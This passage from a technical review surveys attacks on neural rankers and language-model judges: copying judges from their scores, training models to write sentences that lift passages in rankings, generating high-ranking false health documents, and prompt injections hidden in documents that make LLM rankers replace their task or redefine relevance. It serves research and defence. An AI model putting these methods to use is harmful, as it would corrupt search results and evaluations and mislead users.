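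Turning scores into a ranking is easier than the reverse, because an attacker only has to sort them. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to copy language models that grade answers to questions. Companies use these judges to compare and train chatbots. A judge can score one answer, pick the better of two or rank several, and Sun and colleagues wanted a copy that does all three.

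They ask the target only for scores. If it gives three answers 8, 6 and 6, the attacker can write down that the first beats the second and the third, that the other two tie, and what the ranked list is. With ten answers, ten requests yield 45 pairs, while asking the judge about each pair would take 45 requests. (One request to rank all ten would yield 45 pairs as well, so scores are not the cheapest way to get an order. Their advantage is that they also teach the copy to score.)

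Converting a judge's scores into pairs or lists only works if the judge is consistent, and a language model may not be. It scores one answer and chooses between two in separate calls, so the results can conflict. Sun and colleagues tested several judges and found that scores converted into pairs agreed with direct comparisons 88.7% of the time, and scores converted into lists agreed with direct rankings equally often. Direct comparisons and direct rankings agreed with each other 95.0% of the time, perhaps because both show the judge the answers side by side. Weaker judges were less consistent, so the conversion is better suited to stronger judges, which are also the most worth copying.

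Training follows the same sequence. The attacker first chooses which answers to submit, preferring those that differ from earlier choices, leave the copy uncertain, or expose a bias towards long answers or a particular position. The copy then learns from the scores, with some of the target probability spread over neighbouring values so that predicting 7 is penalised less than predicting 2 when the correct score is 8. Next it learns from the derived pairs, and then from the derived lists. It finishes by training on all three together, because later training can erase what it learned earlier.

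The targets included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the copies in the main experiments had between one and two billion parameters. Sun and colleagues report accuracies of up to 73.3% for scores, 87.0% for pairs and 71.6% for lists, and their method beat earlier ones in 475 of 480 comparisons. Accuracy on pairs may be close to its limit, because a copy that reproduced every score perfectly would still contradict the average judge's direct comparisons about 11% of the time.

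## Training a language model to write text that raises a document's rank

Most attackers in the previous section copied the ranker and then searched from scratch for a good edit to each new document. An attacker can also train a model to write the edits. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Led to Mislead* with an attack called CRAFT. They collected sentences that had moved passages up a ranking and trained a language model on them so that it could write a similar sentence for a new query and passage.

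The model learns first from single sentences that worked, then from pairs in which one sentence worked and the other narrowly failed. Bigdeli and colleagues measured the attack with and without the pairs, so theirs is one of the few studies of text attacks that show the effect of adding a pairwise signal.

### Collecting sentences that worked

The target is the reranker MiniLM, as in several of the earlier attacks. For each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries, the researchers chose ten passages to promote, five mid-ranked (positions 51 to 100) and five bottom-ranked (positions 996 to 1,000).

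A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the query, the passage and the top five results, and suggests sentences to add to the passage. The attacker tries each suggestion at different places in the passage and checks where MiniLM ranks it. If no version reaches the top ten, the attacker gives the language model its best attempts and has it try again, for up to five rounds. The model may only add text, and the new sentence may not contain the query or answer it, which rules out plain keyword stuffing.

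This search alone moved 62.2% of mid-ranked and 29.1% of bottom-ranked passages into the top ten. The best place for the new sentence was the beginning of the passage in about two thirds of cases, which fits the extra weight that rerankers like MiniLM give to the start of a text.

The researchers kept a sentence only if it moved a mid-ranked passage into the top ten or a bottom-ranked one into the top 50. This left 5,580 sentences from 875 queries, and they trained the model on 800 of those queries. The MS MARCO test set combines the other 75 with the 125 queries for which the search had failed on all ten passages. These failures make up an eighth of the original sample but five eighths of the test set, so the MS MARCO results probably understate how well the attack works on ordinary queries. The researchers also tested the attack on queries that were not selected this way, 200 each from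 the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems.

### From single successes to pairs

Write $x$ for the model's input (the query, the passage and the top results) and $\pi_\theta(s\mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes sentence $s$. Fine-tuning lowers the average of

$$L_{\text{single}}=-\log\pi_\theta(s^{*}\mid x)$$

where $s^{*}$ is a sentence that worked. The loss makes successful sentences more probable, one at a time. It resembles a pointwise loss, although the attacker needed ranked lists to find out which sentences worked. The training data contains no failures, so the model can't tell which features of a sentence raised the rank and which were incidental.

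Preference training supplies failures. The attacker samples several sentences from the fine-tuned model and has MiniLM rank the passage with each of them. The best-ranked version inside the top ten gives the success, $s^{+}$, and the best-ranked version outside it gives the near miss, $s^{-}$. If five sentences put the passage at positions 4, 9, 13, 40 and 200, the pair consists of the sentences behind positions 4 and 13. Training uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, for which the paper's loss amounts to

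$$L_{\text{pair}}=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(s^{+}\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(s^{-}\mid x)\right]}\right)$$

This is RankNet's loss applied to two sentences instead of two pages, with the model's log-probabilities as the scores and $\beta$ as the scale constant. A sentence's log-probability is a sum over its words, so if both sentences open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel and the loss depends only on the words that follow.

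Standard DPO measures each log-probability relative to its value before preference training, which the printed formula does not do. This discourages the model from drifting away from the fluent sentences it has learned to write. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives the success a log-probability of −42 and the near miss −40. The printed loss starts at 0.80, while the standard loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −40 and −43, the printed loss falls to 0.55 and the standard loss to 0.47. The omission is probably a mistake, since the paper cites the standard method and describes it in terms of likelihood ratios.

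Five ranked sentences form ten pairs, but CRAFT keeps only one. For the lower-ranked sentence in that pair, Bigdeli and colleagues chose one that narrowly missed the top ten, because a sentence ranked much lower would teach the model little. This agrees with the suspicion in *Order-Disorder* that easy pairs add little to a surrogate, but Bigdeli and colleagues didn't test other choices. CRAFT also gets no pair from a passage if all of its sentences reach the top ten or none do.

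### Results with and without the pairs

The researchers trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion. The table shows the share of passages that entered MiniLM's top ten.

| Test set and model | Mid-ranked, fine-tuning only | Mid-ranked, with pairs | Bottom-ranked, fine-tuning only | Bottom-ranked, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Llama | 25.6% | 44.5% | 9.2% | 22.2% |
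| MS MARCO, Qwen | 22.8% | 37.0% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| TREC 2019, Llama | 66.0% | 79.5% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| TREC 2019, Qwen | 67.1% | 76.1% | 40.4% | 52.0% |
| TREC 2020, Llama | 67.7% | 79.7% | 42.9% | 53.8% |
| TREC 2020, Qwen | 63.7% | 75.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% |

Preference training improved all twelve results by 7 to 19 percentage points. Each result covers about 1,000 passages, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that preference training helps bottom-ranked passages most, but they compare relative gains. In percentage points, mid-ranked passages gained more in four of the six rows. For Llama on MS MARCO, for example, the bottom-ranked result rose by 141% (13.0 points) and the mid-ranked result by 74% (18.9 points).

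Most of this would not be visible under the looser measure, which counts any improvement in rank as a success. By that measure, the fine-tuned Llama model already succeeded with 92.7% of mid-ranked passages and every bottom-ranked one on MS MARCO.

The paper doesn't say how the original search did on the test queries, but its totals allow an estimate. The search succeeded with 71% of the mid-ranked passages for the 875 queries that produced training examples, and with none for the other 125. On a test set with 75 queries of the first kind and 125 of the second, that comes to about 27%. The fine-tuned Llama model reached 25.6%, roughly level with the search that produced its examples, and preference training took it well past that level. For moving bottom-ranked passages into the top 50, the same calculation gives 21%, compared with 46.8% after fine-tuning and 70.5% after preference training.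 (Some of the search's failures were probably bad luck, so a second run would do better than these estimates.)

### Other explanations for the gain

Preference training changes several things besides the use of pairs, so the table alone doesn't show that pairs are a better signal than single examples.

This further training gives the attacker more feedback from the target, because MiniLM ranks a new batch of sentences. The model being trained writes these sentences, whereas Qwen3-32B wrote the fine-tuning examples, so the model now learns from its own mistakes. It also trains for longer.

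The amount of training data has a large effect by itself. When the researchers ran the whole procedure, including the pairs, on 40% of the data, the Qwen model moved only about 11% of mid-ranked passages into the top ten. Fine-tuning on all the data without pairs moved 22.8% of them there.

The definition of success also changes for bottom-ranked passages. In fine-tuning, a sentence counted as successful if the passage entered the top 50, and 41% of the bottom-ranked training examples were still outside the top ten. The preference pairs use the top ten as the threshold for every passage. The table uses the same threshold, so some of the improvement may come from training on the outcome being measured.

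A fairer test would fine-tune the model again on only the successful sentences from those sampled for preference training. If that produced the same gain, the near misses would be unnecessary. Another test could train on the full ranking of the sampled sentences with ListMLE, using the same log-probabilities as scores. Bigdeli and colleagues report neither test, nor a model trained only on preferences. Their ablation also lacks an untrained model, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributed. The gain comes from the preference stage as a whole, and it is still unknown how much of it is due to comparing sentences in pairs.

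### Preferences without fine-tuning, and lists in the prompt

*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a preference-only version. It studies competitions in which publishers openly rewrite their pages to rank higher. In each competition, five language models start with the same document and revise it over 30 rounds, seeing only the order of the results. One of them was trained with DPO, with no fine-tuning stage first, on pairs made from the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked documents in earlier rankings.

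A competitor wins a round by ranking first, so five equal competitors would each win 20% of rounds. Mistral was the weakest of the four language models before training, but after training it won 60% of rounds against untrained models of other kinds. With the same training, Gemma won 34% and Qwen won 33%. Llama won 24%, the same as its best untrained opponent. Preference training can therefore work without prior fine-tuning, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model.

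Mordo and colleagues also varied how much of the past ranking they included in the Mistral model's prompt. One prompt contained two documents and their ranks over three rounds, and another contained the whole list over two rounds. The training loss was pairwise in both cases. In the table, "simulated competition" means training data from models competing over many rounds, and "separate rewrites" means training data from one model revising a document several times without opponents.

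| Training data | Opponents | Wins with pairs in the prompt | Wins with lists in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewrites | Other models | 29% | 29% |
| Separate rewrites | Untrained Mistral | 29% | 58% |
| Simulated competition | Other models | 36% | 60% |
| Simulated competition | Untrained Mistral | 71% | 75% |

The list prompt did better than the pair prompt in three of four cases and made no difference in the fourth. But with five competitors, the list prompt contains ten document versions and the pair prompt six, so the model may simply benefit from seeing more text. The source of the training data mattered as much as the prompt. Against other models, the model using the list prompt won 29% of rounds after training on separate rewrites and 60% after training on simulated competitions.

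The most direct comparison of all three signals for text involves no training. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to improve documents from past ranking competitions between students in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*. The prompts showed earlier results as single top-ranked documents, as pairs with the better one marked, or as ranked lists. Across 192 prompt designs and two rankers, the best designs used pairs or lists, and those using single documents did worst. A fourth type, showing how one document's rank had changed over time, performed in between.

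We would expect that order if comparisons help, but the single-document prompts showed only winners, much like CRAFT's fine-tuning data. A fairer pointwise version would have marked single documents as good or bad. Bardas and colleagues give no figures for the single-document prompts, so we don't know how much worse those prompts did.

The best pair prompt and the best list prompt were scored by the average rise in rank divided by the largest possible rise. With LambdaMART as the ranker, the pair prompt scored 0.345 and the list prompt 0.315. With E5, a ranker that compares vectors, the pair prompt scored 0.241 and the list prompt 0.341. In new competitions against students, also ranked by E5, the pair prompt scored 0.098 and the list prompt 0.050. These tests used only 15 to 31 queries each, and they give no consistent reason to prefer lists to pairs.

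### Does the trained model still need the target?

As Bigdeli and colleagues describe it, the finished CRAFT attack still needs access to the target. CRAFT's model writes several sentences, the attacker inserts each one at every possible position, the target ranks every version, and the attacker keeps the best. This contradicts their claim that CRAFT needs the target only during training.

This affects how we should interpret the success rates. If one sentence had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the best of five would succeed 41% of the time. The results may therefore reflect an attacker who can try many versions before publishing one. PRADA, the synonym attack from the previous section, lost most of its success without a similar check, and the paper doesn't test CRAFT without its check. An attacker could rescore the versions with a surrogate instead, but the surrogate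 would again need to be a good copy of the target model.

### Transfer to other rankers

The researchers also tested the Llama model's text on rankers that were not used to train it. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are cross-encoders, the same kind of reranker as MiniLM. Qwen3-Embedding compares vectors, and RankZephyr is a language model that reorders passages in lists of 20. The table shows how often the text got a document into each ranker's top ten.

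| Ranker | Mid-ranked, MS MARCO | Bottom-ranked, MS MARCO | Mid-ranked, TREC 2019 | Bottom-ranked, TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (original target) | 44.5% | 22.2% | 79.5% | 56.9% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1% | 23.5% | 72.3% | 52.6% |
| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 17.0% | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6% | 4.6% | 53.7% | 26.5% |
| RankZephyr | 19.0% | 5.6% | 41.1% | 23.5% |

The attack works almost as well on the other two cross-encoders. All three were trained on MS MARCO, so they probably respond to text in many of the same ways. An attack can transfer without fluent text. Brittle-BERT uses a surrogate's gradients to choose words that often make no sense together. In a test reported in *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), the words it chose using a copy of MiniLM brought 83.6% of mid-ranked passages into ELECTRA's top ten, slightly more than into MiniLM's.

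The attack works less well on the embedding model and the language model, although part of the difference may come from the passages' starting ranks. "Mid-ranked" refers to MiniLM's ranking, and another ranker may have placed the same passage much lower. On Qwen3-Embedding, these MS MARCO passages rose by 129 places on average. A passage that starts between 51 and 100 can rise by at most 99, so some must have started below rank 100.

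The way RankZephyr processes the list may also help it resist attacks. It starts at the end of the list, reorders 20 passages, moves up ten places and repeats. A passage that it receives at position 75 has to finish in the upper half of each of eight successive groups to reach the top ten. But RankZephyr also differs from MiniLM in size and training, so its resistance can't be attributed to listwise ranking alone.

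Earlier attacks lose strength on these rankers too. On MS MARCO, CRAFT kept 62% of its original top-ten rate on Qwen3-Embedding and 43% on RankZephyr, while AttChain, which doesn't train its language model, kept 67% and 46%. CRAFT still moved more mid-ranked passages into the top ten on both rankers, because it started from a higher rate. The paper doesn't report transfer for the model without preference training, so there is no evidence on whether training on preference pairs makes the text transfer better.

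Success with one ranker may not transfer to others. In *RLRF*, the Mistral model that won 60% of rounds with the ranker it had trained on won only 27% to 29% with three others. When Mordo and colleagues trained it on a different ranker, Contriever, it won 44% to 58% with rankers it hadn't seen. Both versions used the same pairwise loss, so the choice of training ranker can greatly affect transfer.

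### Comparison with earlier attacks

The strongest competing methods in the CRAFT paper are EMPRA and AttChain. EMPRA represents each sentence of the passage as a vector, moves the vector in small steps towards the query or the top result, and turns it back into text. It then tries the new sentences at different positions and chooses a version based on coherence and a surrogate's relevance score. This score is a pointwise signal because the surrogate scores one version at a time.

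AttChain, introduced in *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to revise a document over five rounds. In each round, the model picks several higher-ranked documents to learn from, and the attacker keeps the revision that the target ranker places highest. The attack allows more changes when the gap in rank between the document and the one it is learning from is larger. With a total limit of 25 words, the model may change 20 words in a document that starts at position 80 when it learns from the document at position 16.

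| Attack | Mid-ranked, MS MARCO | Bottom-ranked, MS MARCO | Mid-ranked, TREC 2019 | Bottom-ranked, TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 1.4% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9% | 4.2% | 42.1% | 16.1% |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% | 26.2% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 12.2% | 64.8% | 35.0% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 44.2% |
| CRAFT, Qwen | 37.0% | 15.3% | 76.1% | 52.0% |
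| CRAFT, Llama | 44.5% | 22.2% | 79.5% | 56.9% |

CRAFT clearly leads on bottom-ranked passages. On mid-ranked ones, the Llama version leads EMPRA by only about a point, which is not statistically significant, and the Qwen version trails EMPRA. Without preference training, the Llama version would also fall behind IDEM and AttChain on mid-ranked MS MARCO passages. On those passages, CRAFT adds about 20 words or word fragments, compared with 12 for IDEM and 30 for EMPRA.

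*EMPRA* reports much higher figures for its own attack on the same ranker. Across six surrogates, the attack brought 74.3% to 95.6% of mid-ranked MS MARCO passages into the top ten, compared with 43.5% in the CRAFT paper. The selection of failed queries for CRAFT's test set probably explains much of the gap, since the TREC figure of 78.7% falls within *EMPRA*'s range.

The choice of surrogate may also have favoured CRAFT. EMPRA reached 95.6% with a surrogate trained on MiniLM's results, but 74.3% with one trained only on public questions. IDEM and Brittle-BERT also do worse with a public surrogate, as the previous section showed. The CRAFT paper's TREC 2019 results for these three attacks are within 5 percentage points of their results with the public surrogate, so the paper may have used one for them. If it did, the older attacks had far less information about MiniLM than CRAFT had.

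A surrogate model's search accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the attack will work. Of the four public models that *EMPRA* tested as surrogates, the most accurate at search produced the weakest attack on mid-ranked passages, at 74.3% compared with 82.5% to 85.2% for the other three.

The CRAFT comparison also leaves out keyword stuffing. In *EMPRA*, putting the query in front of the passage moved 86.9% of mid-ranked and 47.8% of bottom-ranked passages into the top ten, without a surrogate model or training. CRAFT's rules forbid this because the added text, as with PAT, is meant to go unnoticed.

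*Attack-in-the-Chain* tests which competing documents an attack should learn from. In the full attack, the language model chooses among documents ranked above the target document. This moved documents from the bottom of a 100-result list into the top ten of a BERT reranker in 39.1% of cases. The rate fell to 23.0% when the attack instead used the top five documents in turn. A document just above the target may be a more useful example than the top-ranked one, though the test also changes how the attack chooses documents. These rates aren't comparable with CRAFT's, which come from longer lists.

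### Where one sentence isn't enough

Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model classify the likely causes of 200 of CRAFT's failures. For mid-ranked passages, the most common cause (40 of 100) was that the new sentence repeated what the passage already said. For bottom-ranked passages, 67 of 100 failures involved a topic mismatch. In one case, the query was about the length of a day on Venus, while the passage was about how many days disability hearings take. The language model was given only the texts, so these causes are plausible guesses about MiniLM's behaviour, not measurements.

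Such passages also limit preference training. If none of the sampled sentences reaches the top ten, there is no successful sentence to put in a pair, so the hardest cases provide no training data at that stage.

### Examples without training

Language models can write high-ranking text without special training. In *EMPRA*, GPT-4 received a single instruction to rewrite each passage, and 65.0% of mid-ranked and 28.7% of bottom-ranked passages entered MiniLM's top ten. This result makes it more important that CRAFT's ablation omits a model without such training, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than CRAFT, because the queries were ordinary MS MARCO queries.

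A few-shot attack adds examples to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this method to produce false health information in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*. They gave GPT-4o up to three documents that human assessors had labelled harmful and asked it to write a new document on a health question. The examples could come from unrelated questions. The labels are pointwise and describe a document's accuracy and credibility, not its rank.

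The researchers measured the share of helpful documents that each new document outranked. A document with no advantage would outrank half of them on average. With examples from unrelated questions, the new documents outranked about 90% of the helpful documents across four rankers. This differs from entering the top ten of 1,000 results, since each question had at most ten helpful documents.

The documents' high rankings don't seem to depend on the examples. A version that gave the model only the question and the position to argue for did about as well, reaching 99.2% with one ranker. Adding examples mainly made the text harder to recognise as adversarial. More examples helped up to about five, after which the improvement levelled off.

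The attacker also needs the document to make the false claim, and the rankers ranked relevant, well-written text highly whether or not it did. On the 2020 questions, which were about COVID-19, documents from a smaller DeepSeek model outranked more than 94% of helpful documents with every ranker, but only 31.1% of the DeepSeek documents took the intended position, compared with 67.9% of GPT-4o's.

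## Instructions hidden in documents that language models rank in pairs, sets and lists

In the last two sections, attackers had to make a document look relevant. When the ranker is a general-purpose language model, they can instead put a few lines of instructions for the model in a document, which is called prompt injection. This is possible because the model follows instructions in ordinary language, and its prompt contains both the ranking instructions and the documents' text.

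Hiding instructions requires no surrogate model or gradients, and an attacker can insert the same lines into any document. The attacker's signal therefore matters less here than how the target model compares documents.

### Four ways to ask for a ranking

A pointwise ranker, which sees one document at a time, might rate it from 1 to 5. Whole-number ratings would leave most of a long list tied, so systems often use the probabilities behind the answer. If $P(k\mid q,d)$ is the probability that the model answers $k$, the score is

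$$s(d)=\sum_k k\,P(k\mid q,d)$$

A model that gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 3 scores the document 3.6. Closed models often don't expose these probabilities, which makes pointwise ranking with them less practical.

A pairwise ranker's choice can depend on which of the two documents comes first, so Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, ask about each pair in both orders. If $F(i,j)$ is the probability that the model prefers document $i$ when $i$ comes first, the corrected preference is

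$$p_{ij}=\tfrac12\big(F(i,j)+1-F(j,i)\big)$$

and a document's score is its average preference over its competitors. For 100 documents this takes 9,900 calls, so systems often use a sorting algorithm that needs fewer comparisons.

Setwise ranking repeatedly picks the best document from a small set and uses these choices to build the full order. It can do this with heapsort, which arranges the candidates in a tree. With sets of four, each comparison can cover one document and the three directly below it. A tree for 100 documents then has five levels, so a document at the bottom needs four wins to reach the top. If it has an independent 0.9 probability of winning each comparison, it reaches the top 66% of the time.

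Listwise ranking takes few model calls, but the answer is useful only if the model writes a complete list of labels in the expected form.

In pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, competing documents appear in the same prompt, so text hidden in one document can include instructions for choosing between them.

### Replacing the task and redefining relevance

*The Ranking Blind Spot* introduced two injections for these three formats. Both use a marker, a distinctive string that the attacker adds to the document. One tells the model to stop judging relevance and instead report which document contains the marker. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the marked document counts as the most relevant, whatever it is about.

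To replace the ranker's task, an attacker has to specify the answer the model should give, and so needs to know whether the ranker outputs one label or a whole list. An attacker who instead redefines relevance can use the same wording for every format, because the ranker's own prompt still specifies the form of the answer.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* repeats the experiment on the same eight models. For each combination of model, format and injection, the researchers built 4,096 cases from queries with human relevance grades. A case had two documents for pairwise ranking and four for the other formats. They ran the model on the clean documents, then added the injection to one it had not put first. The attack succeeded if that document now won the pair, became the model's choice from the set, or came first in the list.

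The table shows the success rates on TREC 2019 with the injection at the end of the document.

| Model | Pairs, task replaced | Pairs, relevance redefined | Sets, task replaced | Sets, relevance redefined | Lists, task replaced | Lists, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 30.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 22.1% | 37.9% |
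| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 42.5% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 54.9% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 55.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 92.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 40.3% | 99.8% |

Lists are not safer in general than pairs or sets, although task replacement succeeds much less often on them. For Llama-3.3-70B, its success rate falls from 100% for pairs and 99.8% for sets to 54.6% for lists, but redefining relevance works on the same model in 99.9% of lists.

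This is probably because a model can answer a pairwise or setwise prompt just by naming the marked document, whereas a listwise prompt also requires it to order the other documents. When the attacker redefines relevance, the model can still rank the documents as usual and put the marked one first.

The two smallest models in the table show a different pattern. Redefining relevance changes Qwen3-8B's choice in 8.0% of pairs but 83.8% of sets. No format is safest for all models and both injections.

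The chance rate is 50% for pairs and 25% for these sets and lists of four. Qwen3-8B's 22.1% for task replacement in lists is therefore no better than random ordering. Its 8.0% for redefinition in pairs means the model mostly kept its original choice.

### An error in the original list prompt

The original task-replacement injection for lists also contained an error that made models produce invalid answers. The researchers who repeated the study contacted the original team and used a corrected version for the list figures above. Its wording differs from that of the injection for pairs and sets, so the drop from 100% to 54.6% can't be attributed to the change of format alone. For this reason, the researchers left task replacement in lists out of their later analyses.

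They don't describe the error. The version printed in *The Ranking Blind Spot* requires a single letter as the answer, which is valid for a pair but not for a list, so a mismatch like this may have caused the error.

Even with the correction, Llama-3.3-70B returned a usable list in only 2,919 of 4,096 cases. The attack succeeded in 1,595 of those, which is 54.6% of the usable lists but 38.9% of all cases. The 1,177 cases without a usable list may still be harmful, because the search engine then has to fall back on some other order.

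### What is known about pointwise ranking

Neither study tests pointwise ranking, although comparing it with the other methods seems quite feasible. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* excludes it because the injections target choices among several documents, and also notes that pointwise ranking often needs probabilities that closed models don't provide. But the open models do provide them, and an attacker could easily tell a model to give a high rating instead of choosing a marked document.

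The closest evidence comes from language models that grade texts one at a time. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests instructions hidden in scientific papers that a model reviews, using papers that scored below 8 without an injection. The instructions raised Gemini-3-Flash's score in 75.95% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 9.50%. Scoring one document at a time therefore doesn't prevent prompt injection, and the success rate can vary widely between models.

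Added text can also fool pointwise judges even when it contains no instructions. According to *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), language models that rate relevance often give perfect scores to passages with irrelevant sentences added.

Two studies compare pointwise and pairwise judging directly, but they reach opposite conclusions. Both concern judges that assess generated text, not search rankers.

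Raina and colleagues searched for a short phrase that would improve a language model judge's assessment of any text. They built the phrase one word at a time, trying every word in a vocabulary and keeping the one that improved the assessment most. On FlanT5-xl, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, a four-word phrase raised the average overall score for summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. When the judge compared summaries in pairs, the best phrase raised the average chance of winning from 50% to only 51.3%. That chance reached 57.1% when they attacked consistency instead of overall quality.

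Raina and colleagues suggest that pairwise scoring is harder to attack because the phrase has to work whatever the competing text is. Phrases made to attack pointwise scoring transferred to other models with mixed success. Raina and colleagues did not test whether the pairwise phrases transferred, because those phrases had so little effect on FlanT5-xl.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, instead changed the style of the answer that a language-model judge ranked lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the ranking in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only about 9% of comparisons based on separate scores.

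The two results may both be right. In a controlled test where the answers met the formatting instructions equally well, judges gave tied scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring answers separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. A small difference in style can decide a close pair without changing either score. An optimised phrase has a much stronger effect and can raise a score close to its maximum. If this explanation holds, pointwise scoring resists weak manipulation better than pairwise comparison does, but resists strong manipulation less well. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of change on the same judges.

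### Model size

*The Ranking Blind Spot* concludes that stronger models are easier to manipulate, presumably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The reproduction broadly supports this. When models compare documents in pairs and the hidden instruction replaces the ranking task, the attack's success rate rises from 15.6% for the Gemma-3 model with 1 billion parameters to 61.2% at 4 billion, 95.5% at 12 billion and 99.1% at 27 billion.

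The pattern is less consistent among the Qwen3 models. Task replacement succeeds against the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, in 99.9% of pairs. Redefining relevance succeeds against the same model in 75.3% of pairs, compared with 3.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Even among the Gemma-3 models, redefining relevance in pairs succeeds less often at 27 billion parameters (70.9%) than at 12 billion (91.6%).

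One test in the original study suggests the opposite. The researchers took the top ten Google results for everyday queries, had Llama-3 rerank the pages by comparing them in pairs, and injected a redefinition of relevance into the page that came last. Across eleven versions of the ranking prompt, that page moved an average of 3.5 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.5 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The sample is tiny, with ten queries for the smaller model and apparently eight for the larger one, since all its averages are multiples of an eighth.

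These shifts are also much smaller than one would expect from the near-perfect success rates on passages. Length may partly explain this. In the reproduction, the attacks worked best on DBpedia, whose entries average about 50 words, and less well on longer documents, where the injection makes up a smaller share of the text. Full web pages are longer still. But length isn't the only factor, because the attacks were less successful on SciFact, with 214 words per document, than on Touché-2020, with 292.

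### Placement

The injection's position in the document can also matter. In the original study, the result for Qwen3-32B drops from 95.1% to 58.8% when the redefinition moves from the end of the document to the start, although the study calls the attack "position-agnostic". The reproduction found almost the same drop.

For most models, where the injected instruction appeared in a document made little difference when documents were ranked in pairs. In sets, an instruction at the end often worked 10 to 20 points better than one at the start. A prompt with four documents puts more text between the start of a document and the model's answer, which may weaken an early instruction.

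A document's position in the prompt also affects its ranking. Zhang and colleagues promoted films just by reordering the candidates, and found that items did best in the early middle of the list. On Amazon book data, 50 random orders were enough to put up to 57% of the target items in the top five, far more than with films. The effect didn't decrease steadily as models got larger. An attacker who can influence both the candidates' order and the document's text may therefore have two ways to promote it, although these studies test them separately.

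### Flan-T5

The injections rarely worked on Flan-T5. Averaged across pairs and sets, they succeeded in 3.2% of cases against the 0.8-billion-parameter version and 3.3% against the 3-billion-parameter version, compared with 70.2% against Qwen3-0.6B. Flan-T5 has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions before a decoder writes the answer, while the other models in the reproduction have only a decoder, which processes text from left to right.

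For lists, the paper reports an attack success rate of 0% for both Flan-T5 models. The prompt didn't suit Flan-T5, which failed to write valid lists even without an attack, so these results don't show any resistance.

A low success rate can also mean that a model ranks badly. Gemma-3-1B resists most injections, but its nDCG@10 on clean documents is 0.233, far below the 0.506 of BM25, the word-matching formula that supplies the candidates. Poor ranking doesn't explain the low success rate against Flan-T5, which scores 0.660 and 0.695 without an attack and about the same under attack.

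The researchers attribute Flan-T5's resistance to its encoder and its training on filling gaps in text, and recommend such models for more secure ranking. But they tested only one encoder–decoder family, and Flan-T5 is older than the other models and trained differently, so its resistance may have other causes. That resistance to plain instructions doesn't extend to optimised text, since Raina and colleagues pushed FlanT5-xl's scores close to the maximum with four words.

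A mixture-of-experts design, in which a model activates only some of its parameters for each word, also made little difference. The injections succeeded in 84.8% of cases on average against Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has this design, and in 83.6% against the ordinary Qwen3-32B.

### Damage to a whole results page

Changing a language model's choice among four documents may do little harm to a search engine, especially if none of the four is relevant. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* therefore also tests complete rankings. BM25 found the candidates for each query, and a language model reranked the top 100 by setwise comparison with heapsort. The researchers injected instructions into every candidate that human judges had graded irrelevant.

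Averaged over 15 models, nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295. Three of them, the two Flan-T5 models and Gemma-3-1B, lost no accuracy overall. For the other 12, the average fell from 0.691 to 0.235, less than half of BM25's score alone. The worst result was for Llama-3.3-70B, which dropped from 0.729 to 0.074 when the injection replaced the task and came at the end of the documents.

The researchers chose setwise ranking because it seemed the most vulnerable format and because testing every format would have taken more computing time. The experiment therefore can't show whether pairwise or listwise ranking would have been less vulnerable.

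They also rightly call the attack unrealistic, because the attacker would have to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. Only the relevant documents would then lack an injection, so a ranker that follows the injected instructions would push them down.

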